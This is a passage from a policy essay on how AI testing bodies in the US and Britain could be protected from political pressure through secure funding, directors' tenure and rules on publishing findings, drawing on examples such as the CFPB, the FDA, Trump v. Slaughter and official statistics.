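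Vought resumed requesting funds in January 2026 because Jackson's order required it, but the sums shrank each quarter, from $145 million to $75.8 million and then $51.7 million. Vought (2026), in *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, told the Federal Reserve that he gave the last figure only to comply with the court, and that a "significantly smaller budget" would be enough. He had requested nothing in the first quarter, so the Bureau received $272.5 million for the year, about 58% of its new, lower cap and 37% of what it had received two years earlier. In July he also urged a House committee to limit the Bureau's funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

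The Bureau is still open, largely because of the courts. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration's plan to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Vought has since left, and Mark Paoletta, the acting director, must now request the money (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*).

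The Bureau appealed Davila's ruling in May, but it might be challenging only the order's unlimited duration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026). The Oregon case was still open in November. In Congress, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have backed a bill to restore the Bureau's funding and lock it in, according to Berry's *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (2026). Opponents have introduced bills to lower the cap to zero.

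The Federal Reserve has never refused a funding request from the Bureau. The money stopped because the official entitled to request it wanted the agency to close. Congress could protect a testing body from this by setting a minimum payment and a payment date, so that no request is needed. It would also need to require the body to spend the money on testing, because a hostile director could otherwise leave it unspent.

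The non-profit groups in California had a right to sue because federal law entitles the public to mortgage lending data and reports on consumer complaints, which the Bureau produces and the groups use. A legal duty to publish test results might give outside researchers similar grounds to sue if somebody cut off a testing body's money.

### Fees from regulated firms

Fees from industry are a more likely model for AI testing bodies than central bank income, because central banks have no obvious connection with AI testing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has unusual freedom to set its own fees. Each year its board decides how much money it needs, without a vote by MPs. It then proposes fee rates, consults the firms and sets the rates in binding rules. Firms with more regulated business generally pay more. The FCA collects the money itself, about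 £780 million in 2025–26, and can withdraw permission to operate from firms that don't pay.

Ministers keep other controls over the FCA. The Treasury appoints its chair and chief executive and can order an independent review of how efficiently it uses its money. The FCA must also give the Treasury most of the fines it collects, keeping only enough to cover its enforcement costs, so it cannot profit from fining firms.

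The FCA controls its own budget but can still be pressured. In 2024 it proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating. Financial companies and the chancellor objected strongly, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the main part of the plan, even though nobody had threatened its income.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its money from fees, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of that budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it licenses. In fiscal 2025, it had to recover roughly $800 million of a budget of about $940 million. The commission charges by the hour to review applications and inspect plants, and charges each working reactor an annual fee of several million dollars.

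Charging fees to cover a budget that Congress sets gives a testing body some protection from budget cuts but little from political hostility. If Congress cut $10 million from the part of the budget that fees cover, the fees would fall by about the same amount. Taxpayers would save almost nothing, but a Congress that wanted less inspection could still make the cut.

Hourly charges would also be a poor choice for AI testing. If a model behaved suspiciously, testers would spend longer on it and its developer would pay more, which would give the developer a reason to object to thorough testing. An annual charge avoids this because it does not depend on how long the tests take.

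### Drug reviews and audit oversight

Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines. In fiscal 2026 an application with clinical data costs about $4.7 million, and companies also pay yearly fees for approved products. The law that allows these fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with the industry, then sends the package to Congress. Congress must also release the money in each year's spending law.

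Congress tied the FDA's drug review fees to its public funding to discourage later Congresses from replacing one with the other. The FDA must keep spending a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews, and it may collect the fees only if its public funding stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. If legislators cut funding below that level, the FDA would also lose the fees, which pay for roughly two-thirds of its drug review work.

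The FDA can collect fees from drug companies only if its public funding stays above a set minimum. This rule works because the companies cannot sell a new medicine without FDA approval, so they lobby for the agency to have enough reviewers. AI developers can release a model without waiting for a test result. If their levy lapsed whenever the public grant fell too low, some of them might lobby for a lower grant. A testing body would be safer with a minimum grant and a levy, each of which continued if the other failed.

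Renewal every five years can also turn into a crisis. In 2022 President Biden signed the renewal on the last day before the old fees expired. A testing body's staff might leave before they knew whether Congress would meet such a deadline.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It replaced an oversight system that the accounting profession had funded voluntarily. In 2000, the profession had refused to pay for some reviews that its overseers wanted.

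The board is a non-profit corporation with legal powers. It proposes a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, must approve both the budget and the fee. Listed companies pay most of the money, in proportion to their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. Collection is simple because an auditor may not give a company a clean opinion while its fee is overdue.

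The main payers are therefore not the firms under inspection, so an audit firm that dislikes a report cannot retaliate by withholding the support fee. Thousands of companies share the cost, so the funding depends little on any one of them. A government could copy this by charging large buyers of AI services as well as developers, although it would have to send more bills and deal with more disputes over who counts as a buyer.

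Politicians can influence the board's budget through the SEC, which must approve it. After Trump appointed a new SEC chairman, the commission approved a 2026 budget about 9% smaller than the previous year's. The House had also voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, in the same bill that reduced the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cap. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the proposal to abolish the board did not belong in a budget bill either, and senators left it out.

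### A levy on five developers

Suppose a government wants to raise $100 million a year for a testing body from five developers, in proportion to what they earn from AI in that country. Let B be the amount it wants to raise, Rᵢ the revenue of developer i, and R the five developers' total revenue. Developer i then pays:

Lᵢ = B × Rᵢ / R

If five developers earn $100 billion between them, a $100 million levy is 0.1% of their revenue. Developer A, which earns $40 billion, pays $40 million. If A leaves the market, the result depends on whether the law fixes the total levy or the rate.

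| Developer | AI revenue | Levy at first | After A leaves, fixed total | After A leaves, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $40 million | – | – |
| B | $25 billion | $25 million | $41.7 million | $25 million |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| D | $12 billion | $12 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| E | $8 billion | $8 million | $13.3 million | $8 million |
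| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $60 million |

With a fixed rate, the testing body loses 40% of its income when A leaves. If it spends 60% of its income on testers who cost $250,000 each, the number it can employ falls from 240 to 144.

If the total is fixed, the body keeps its staff, but each of the other developers pays two-thirds more. Developer B now provides almost 42% of the money, so the testers depend on B about as much as they did on A. American nuclear plant owners have had a milder version of this problem. After several reactors closed in the 2010s, the owners of the others complained about paying a larger share of the regulator's costs. In 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for each reactor.

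A developer is unlikely to abandon $40 billion of sales to avoid a $40 million levy. It is more likely to rearrange its business so that less of its revenue is subject to the levy, for example by selling its models through a cloud company. The levy should therefore apply to all sales to customers in the country, whoever the seller is. The law could also base each bill on average revenue over the previous three years and keep charging a developer for past sales after it leaves the market, which would give the testing body time to adjust to the lost income.

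A lawsuit is a more realistic threat. Developer A might argue that the levy was a tax and that Congress had wrongly let an agency set it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject a similar argument about the charges telecoms companies pay to support phone and internet services in rural areas, schools and libraries. The majority found that Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A law that fixed both the levy's total and its formula would probably be safer still.

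Even a case that A eventually lost could leave the testing body $80 million short, if a court let A withhold payment for two years. The law should therefore require developers to pay while their cases are being decided. That would protect the testing body during the case, but if A won, the body would owe it $80 million, most of a year's income.

The body could build a reserve to cover refunds and unpaid bills. Raising $110 million a year instead of $100 million would produce $50 million in five years, enough to refund one year of A's payments, which would have risen to $44 million. But a reserve might give officials a reason to withhold funding, since Vought cited the Bureau's reserves as his reason for requesting no money. It would be simpler for the Treasury to promise to cover these costs and recover the money later where it could.

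The government could also cap each developer's share at 25% of the total and pay the difference itself. Developer A would then pay $25 million instead of $40 million, the five developers together would pay $85 million, and the government would add $15 million. If A left or stopped paying, the gap would be $25 million. Taxpayers would be subsidising the largest developer's bill, which would be hard to explain, but the testers would depend less on that developer.

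A British levy on AI developers would depend partly on the US government. Most of the companies paying it would be American, and the US has objected to taxes that fall mainly on its technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax. A British levy could face similar pressure, even if every developer were willing to pay.

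### Whether payers capture the body they fund

Critics of industry funding worry that a testing body would treat developers as customers. The FDA's record provides some evidence for this. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported that medicines the agency had approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. The FDA disputed some of the data, but a later study that Carpenter led found a similar pattern.

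The deadlines came from the law that introduced the fees, and the industry has since helped negotiate them. They also got useful medicines to patients sooner. Congress could have imposed deadlines while paying for the reviews with public money, so the studies do not show that fees alone made reviewers careless. The studies are a better argument against letting payers negotiate how a public body does its work than against fees themselves.

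AI developers already have more leverage over testers than a levy would give them, because a company can refuse to share an unreleased model with AISI or the US centre but could not lawfully refuse to pay a compulsory charge. Under a levy, though, developers would ask what they were getting for their money, and a director facing complaints from five payers might drop an expensive line of tests to appease them.

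The government can reduce this risk by having the tax authority calculate and collect the levy, so that the people who test a company's model never discuss its bill. The law could give developers no role in choosing the director or the tests, and no discount for a good result. It could also require the testing body to publish any request from a developer to change a test or delay a report. These measures would not stop testers from hoping for jobs at the companies, a problem that also exists under public funding.

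A body that sets its own levy may also be tempted to exaggerate how alarming its findings are if its income rises with public fear of AI. A legal cap on the total levy would reduce this temptation, which is a good reason to set one rather than copy the FCA's freedom to choose its own budget.

### What legislators give up

An annual budget vote lets elected politicians review an agency's work and change its priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that financial regulation involves political choices as well as technical ones, and that independence makes an agency less accountable for those choices. This loss of accountability matters most when an agency writes rules and punishes companies, as the Bureau does. A testing body that only reports findings has much less power to misuse, though it can still waste money or test for the wrong things.

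Legislators can watch for this without controlling the money every year. Federal auditors examine the Bureau's accounts annually, its director is supposed to testify to both houses of Congress twice a year, and recent spending laws require the Bureau to publish its funding requests. A testing body could be subject to the same requirements, and any outside review of its mandate could also cover its levy.

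Exempting an agency from the annual budget vote also creates political opposition. Members of Congress began trying to bring the Bureau's budget under their control within months of its creation, and some of its opponents objected as much to how it was funded as to its work. The US centre currently has support from both parties, but it might lose some of that support if its backers demanded funding outside Congress's control.

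Britain's AISI cannot impose a levy without an Act of Parliament. The Treasury normally treats compulsory charges on an industry as taxes, and a department usually needs the Treasury's agreement to keep and spend the proceeds. Unless the Act let AISI keep the money, developers could pay the levy in full while AISI's budget stayed the same.

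## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Secure funding pays a testing body's staff, but the body also depends on the director who signs its reports. Russell Vought showed how much harm a hostile head can do to a well-funded agency. A director who fears dismissal can do less visible harm by delaying or softening reports. The rules on tenure largely determine how much a director has to fear.

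### The parts of tenure

Legislators can set the length of a director's term, when it starts, the grounds for dismissal and who takes over when the post becomes vacant. They can also replace the single director with a board.

A long term may let a director outlast an angry minister. If the term is renewable, though, the director may grow more cautious as it runs out, because the person who decides on renewal is often the one embarrassed by the testing body's reports. A single non-renewable term removes the worry about renewal, but not the temptation to please a future employer in industry.

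The timing of a director's term determines which politicians appoint the director. Suppose Congress gave the US centre's director a six-year term from mid-2027, with later terms starting in mid-2033 and mid-2039. The president elected in 2028 would appoint nobody unless the director left early, while the presidents elected in 2032 and 2036 would appoint one director each. A director whom the current president did not choose has less reason to be loyal, which makes candour easier, but the president also has less reason to listen.

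An official who serves at will can lose the job for any reason or none. For-cause protection limits dismissal to stated reasons, which in American law are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but a president can still allege one of them. In August 2025 Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that he was removing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. Cook sued, and a judge let her keep working. Ten months later the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while the case continued, as FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* reports. The head of a testing body could spend a year on a case like this, even if they won.

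Protection from dismissal doesn't help when a post is vacant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no Senate-confirmed director from January 2017 to January 2025, under presidents of both parties. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated one in November 2026, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Acting heads, however capable, are easy to replace and may want the permanent job. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 normally limits acting service in a Senate-confirmed post to 210 days. The limit does not apply while the Senate considers a nominee, and once it expires officials can often do most of the job without the acting title.

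A board is harder to take over quickly. If five members serve staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a new president needs about three years to appoint a majority without dismissing anyone. Many American boards also allow no more than three members from one party. That rule fails if a president dismisses the other party's members and leaves their seats empty, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Boards are also slow, and five commissioners who had to agree on the wording might not have matched AISI's six-day turnaround on Mythos.

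### Three leaders in four months

The US centre had three leaders between April and July 2026, and none of them had a fixed term. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April and lost the job in under a week. The Ukrainian news article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said that officials pushed Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, while the administration was fighting with the company.

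Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over as CAISI director and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was new to government leadership, since NIST had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. He still held both jobs in November.

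For-cause protection might have kept Burns in the post, because having worked for a developer is neither neglect nor misconduct. It is still a conflict of interest, and a law could list disqualifying ties so that officials had to consider them before appointing anyone. No tenure rule could have made Fall stay. A time limit on acting service would have helped after Fall left, but the 1998 Act does not cover the centre's director, because the Senate does not confirm that post. Raman can therefore remain acting director indefinitely. If the Act did apply, its 210-day limit would run out in mid-February 2027 unless Trump nominated somebody.

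### The Labor Statistics dismissal

The experience of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly American jobs figures, shows how much a fixed term protects on its own. The Senate confirms the Bureau's commissioner for four years, but the law adds "unless sooner removed", so the president can end the term at any time. The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, and she took office in January 2024.

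On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed McEntarfer that afternoon, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. She had about two and a half years left in her term, but this did not delay her dismissal.

The bureau's routines protected its figures better than her fixed term protected McEntarfer. Staff compile the figures by published methods and release them on dates set long in advance, and the commissioner sees the results only once they are final. After McEntarfer's dismissal, her deputy, a career official, took over. The next report, on 5 September, showed weaker job growth, with 22,000 new jobs in August and a revised loss of 13,000 in June. The requirement for Senate confirmation also helped. Trump's first choice as successor, the conservative economist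 E.J. Antoni, met resistance from Republican senators, and the White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

A testing body would find it harder to carry on like this, because it has no monthly release to publish and its experts have to judge which models to test and which results matter. A new director who wanted to please the president could do so by testing fewer models or publishing less, without falsifying anything.

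### From Myers to Slaughter

Congress had never given McEntarfer for-cause protection. The dispute over whether Congress may give it to anyone in the executive branch is much older than her case, and the Supreme Court has changed its answer more than once.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court considered a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. Chief Justice William Taft, a former president, held that the law was unconstitutional because a president must be able to remove the people who carry out the laws on his behalf.

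Nine years later the Court limited that principle in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC used no executive power because it helped Congress, for example by investigating and writing reports, and helped the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection.

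The Court extended this protection in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) to an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. It classed the counsel as an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under another official below the president. It began to retreat in 2010, when it struck down the protection for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, who could be dismissed only for cause by a commission whose own members were also protected. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled by five votes to four that Congress could not protect a single director who ran an agency with substantial executive power. That ruling allowed Trump to dismiss the Bureau's director in February 2025 without giving a reason.

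Until 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of boards such as the FTC from dismissal without cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, because the FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It left aside specialised courts such as the Tax Court and the Federal Reserve, whose protection the Court upheld the same day in Cook's case.

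### The argument for presidential control

The majority starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out. The framers had watched state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and they deliberately rejected that arrangement. Alexander Hamilton argued that dividing executive power tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". One person cannot carry out every law, so a president needs deputies. If he cannot dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes while he takes the blame. The majority also relies on the first Congress, which in 1789 debated at length how department heads should be removed and, on the majority's reading, concluded that the Constitution already let presidents dismiss them.

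The democratic argument for letting the president remove commissioners does not depend on that history. Voters who cannot remove a bad commissioner themselves can vote out the president who keeps one. An agency protected from the president still needs money and goodwill from Congress, so it remains subject to politics, and committee chairs may gain the influence that the president loses. The majority takes this point partly from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

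The argument has some force for AI testing. If the US centre declared a model harmless and somebody then used it to make a weapon, a president who could not dismiss the director could fairly deny responsibility. If the director raised a false alarm about an American model during a war, the president would face the consequences but could not remove the director. It is also hard to say where Congress's power ends if it may protect any official whenever that seems reasonable. The majority warns that Congress could take over whole departments this way, and gives Commerce, which houses the centre, as one example.

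Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only through impeachment. In her account, the Congress of 1789 decided only that presidents could dismiss officers without the Senate's consent, not that Congress could never limit the grounds for dismissal. Congress and presidents of both parties have been creating protected commissions since 1887. Presidents also keep considerable control over such agencies, because they often choose the chair, influence the budget and can dismiss a member who neglects the job. Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters but argued that stability and impartiality do too, and that elected politicians should weigh these goals against each other.

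The majority's own evidence also supports protecting the director of a body that only reports facts. The majority quotes Hamilton's view that a single executive helps people in "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". Voters will struggle to discover that a president ignored a warning if he can dismiss the person who gave it before anyone else hears of it. A director who can neither block a model nor write a rule takes no decision away from the president. These arguments don't settle what the Constitution allows, but they give Congress a good reason to protect testers as far as the Court permits.

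### What Congress can still give

After *Slaughter*, the protection available to the head of a testing body depends on who appoints them, whom the body serves and what powers it has.

| Head of the testing body | Can Congress require a cause for dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Presidential appointee who can make rules or punish companies | No |
| Presidential appointee whose agency only investigates and reports | Unsettled |
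| Director whom a department head appoints | Possibly, under rulings from 1886 and 1988 that are now in doubt |
| Director who works for Congress | Probably, if the body has no executive power |

Congress can give any of them a fixed term. The majority accepts terms "subject to Presidential removal in the interim", the kind McEntarfer had.

The Court did not decide whether a body that only investigates and reports uses executive power. It pointed to an earlier ruling that such work may merely help Congress to legislate, and it accepted that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the president's control. But it added that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies upon the president. A testing body that reported to Congress would therefore have a fairly good claim to protection. The US centre's claim is weaker, because it sits in the Commerce Department and helps the administration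 carry out its policy. The dissenters doubted that a limited role would protect an agency's independence. They listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and cannot fine companies or set safety standards, among the agencies likely to lose theirs. Trump had already dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, another investigative body, in 2025.

Giving the centre more power would probably make its head easier to dismiss. According to the majority, an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Voluntary testing arguably does not fit that description. Demanding an unreleased model from an unwilling developer might fit it, and licensing private auditors, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft proposes, almost certainly would. Congress may have to choose between giving the centre power to compel access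 and protecting its head from dismissal.

A more junior director may have stronger legal protection from dismissal than a senior one. The commerce secretary appoints the head of the US centre, who is therefore probably an inferior officer at most. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of such officers, and that *Slaughter* did not expressly address them. But the exception covers officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and the head of a testing centre has some of both kinds of authority. *Slaughter* also leaves open whether a president could dismiss an inferior officer without going through the secretary. Justice Sotomayor noted that the government's reasoning would seem to allow this, and that its lawyer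 did not deny it.

The director's staff may also be vulnerable. Civil service law ordinarily protects them from arbitrary dismissal but excludes people in policy-related posts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a 2026 rule extends this exclusion to "tens of thousands" more positions.

Congress can also discourage dismissals without forbidding them. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before a board can act, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. Confirmation was useful at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although it would also leave the centre's top post empty for longer. The other two ideas suit a regulator better than a testing body, because they are meant to stop a president's allies from acting alone. A president who wants to suppress test results does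 not need the board to act, and could dismiss enough members to leave it unable to approve a report.

Another option is to require notice before a dismissal. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general, an official who looks for fraud and waste inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without doing so. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. A notice rule would not keep the head of a testing body in the job either, but 30 days might be long enough to publish a finished report, if the law let the director publish without anyone's approval.

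### Appointments in Britain

Parliament faces no constitutional limit of this kind. It could pass an Act giving AISI's director a long term and strong protection from dismissal, as it has for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending. The Comptroller serves a single ten-year term, and the King can remove them early only if both Houses of Parliament ask him to. A committee of MPs can also veto the appointment of the Office for Budget Responsibility's leaders, but AISI's leaders have no protection comparable to either of these.

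Most chairs and board members of British public bodies have moderate protection. For posts on an official list, the government's Governance Code on Public Appointments requires a panel to assess the candidates and tell the minister which are suitable, and the minister then chooses. Ministers may pick somebody the panel rejected, or skip the competition in exceptional cases, but they have to tell the Commissioner for Public Appointments and justify the decision publicly. Terms usually last three to five years, and the code discourages anyone from serving more than two terms or ten years in one post. MPs question the candidates for some senior posts but can rarely block them. The code does more to expose favouritism in appointments than to prevent dismissals. Protection from dismissal depends on each body's founding Act or on the terms of the appointment.

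AISI's director is a civil servant. Departments must normally recruit civil servants on merit through open competition, and ordinary employment law limits their dismissal. These rules protect a director's employment better than the director's hold on the post, because managers can move civil servants to other work without dismissing them. Even very senior officials can lose their posts quickly. Kwasi Kwarteng removed Sir Tom Scholar, the Treasury's top civil servant, within days of becoming chancellor in September 2022. Scholar received compensation but did not get the job back.

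The chair and vice-chair owe their positions more directly to politicians. Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became AISI, and Hogarth has kept the role under two later prime ministers. When the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair in September 2026, it did not specify a term length or mention a competition for the post.

This informality has worked well so far. It let ministers recruit people with rare expertise quickly, and Hogarth kept the job when the governing party changed. But a prime minister who disliked a report could replace the chair just as quickly. Ministers could add both roles to the list of posts the code covers and publish a fixed term for each, without waiting for an Act. A later government could reverse this, but it would have to do so openly.

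## Control over what is published

Even a director with a secure post usually needs other people's permission to publish. Before a finding is published, several people can delay, soften or stop it, often for good reasons.

### From the test to the public

A developer that shares an unreleased model normally signs an agreement that protects its trade secrets, and it sees the results early so it can fix weaknesses. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre in May. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described them, so outsiders have little way to check what the centre may publish.

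| Who can intervene | Usual reason | What can happen to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses | It loses details or comes out late |
| Host agency | Accuracy | Reviewers soften it or hold on to the draft |
| Security officials | Risk of misuse | They classify all or part of it |
| Minister's office or White House | Timing or policy | It waits for a better moment, or never appears |

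Edits that soften a finding are harder to notice than a ban on publishing it. Suppose testers find that a model broke into a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. The developer asks them to leave out the number because it might attract attackers. A reviewer at the host agency wants a reminder that the network had no defenders, and an official in the minister's office suggests "some capability" as a fairer summary. Each request is defensible, but the public reads only that the model "showed some capability against undefended networks".

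Findings can also reach the public through a developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, but none found by the US centre. No minister has to approve a system card, but the developer decides what goes into it.

### The American halt

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. Officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop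 biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing and share its results within the government.

The order moved some of this work towards the security agencies. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the security concerns and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible".

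The centre published some work in 2026, although ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed two weeks later and covers another Chinese model. The centre also still publishes methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model helps people with a task. None of these is a report on a new American model, although the centre and UK AISI published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024.

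Security does not fully explain this pattern. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models' scores on a test of their ability to build attacks against the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and the Chinese GLM-5.2 21%, with some of the American models' safeguards switched off. If the centre could safely publish those scores as a comparison, it could probably have published similar ones in a report on the American models. The administration could reply that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, while a report on an unreleased American model would give attackers new information.

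Security is an even weaker explanation for the omission of findings on Chinese propaganda, which would not help anyone build a weapon. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", which left the decision to officials. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that these findings had stopped appearing. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. Khanna also asked for the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports, and set a deadline of 1 September.

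The halt faced few checks. Nobody had to publish an order or give reasons to Congress, and Budd cited the Journal's story as his source. The halt does not prove that the security reasons were a pretext.

Outsiders also struggled to get related documents. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law for documents on the White House's framework for testing models, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two senators were asking how much industry had influenced the framework. Until it is public, outsiders cannot tell what testers may publish under it.

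### The British letter

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

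The next day, Burnham quoted the letter, including the directors' caveat about uncertainty, to a committee of MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that he had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. So a government's own testers can give the prime minister an alarming assessment, and the public can read it within a day.

But Burnham chose to release the letter, and it supported his own plans. On the same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and called for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The test would have been harder if AISI had written that one of the government's own AI services was unsafe, or that a company about to invest in Britain had ignored a serious fault. No law would have required Burnham to publish that letter, and AISI's directors are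 civil servants who could not easily have published it against his wishes.

Political leaders in both countries decided whether to allow publication. They reached different decisions, but neither testing body had a legal right to publish if the leaders refused.

### Rules from official statistics

Governments have long faced a similar temptation with statistics. A minister who sees bad unemployment figures, for example, may want to delay them. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority and required it to write a code of practice. Bodies that produce the most important official statistics must follow the code by law.

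Under the code, a department's chief statistician, not its ministers, decides what to release and when. Departments publish a calendar of releases a year ahead and normally confirm the exact date at least four weeks in advance. Everyone gets the figures at the same time, and ministers must keep their comments separate from the statisticians' report. The Authority can also correct politicians in public. In 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for misusing a figure about Britain's payments to the European Union.

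The 2007 Act let ministers set the rules on early access to statistics themselves, and in 2008 they allowed selected ministers and officials to see figures up to 24 hours before release. Statisticians objected that this gave politicians a day to plan how to present the figures and made leaks more likely. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics ended the practice for its own figures, but some departments kept it.

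The White House budget office sets most American rules for releasing official statistics through directives. Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, from 1985, requires agencies to announce the release dates of major economic indicators in advance and stops officials from commenting until after the release. It also lets the president see the figures early. About an hour before the jobs figures came out in June 2018, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to them, and traders took this as a sign of good news. Directive No. 4, from 2008, applies similar rules to other statistics.

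The White House budget office can rewrite its own directives, which makes them weaker than an Act of Congress. In 2024 it put some of the main principles into a regulation, which takes longer to change. Despite the directives' weakness, fixed routines helped the monthly jobs report continue after Trump dismissed the official in charge of it.

### Release dates for AI tests

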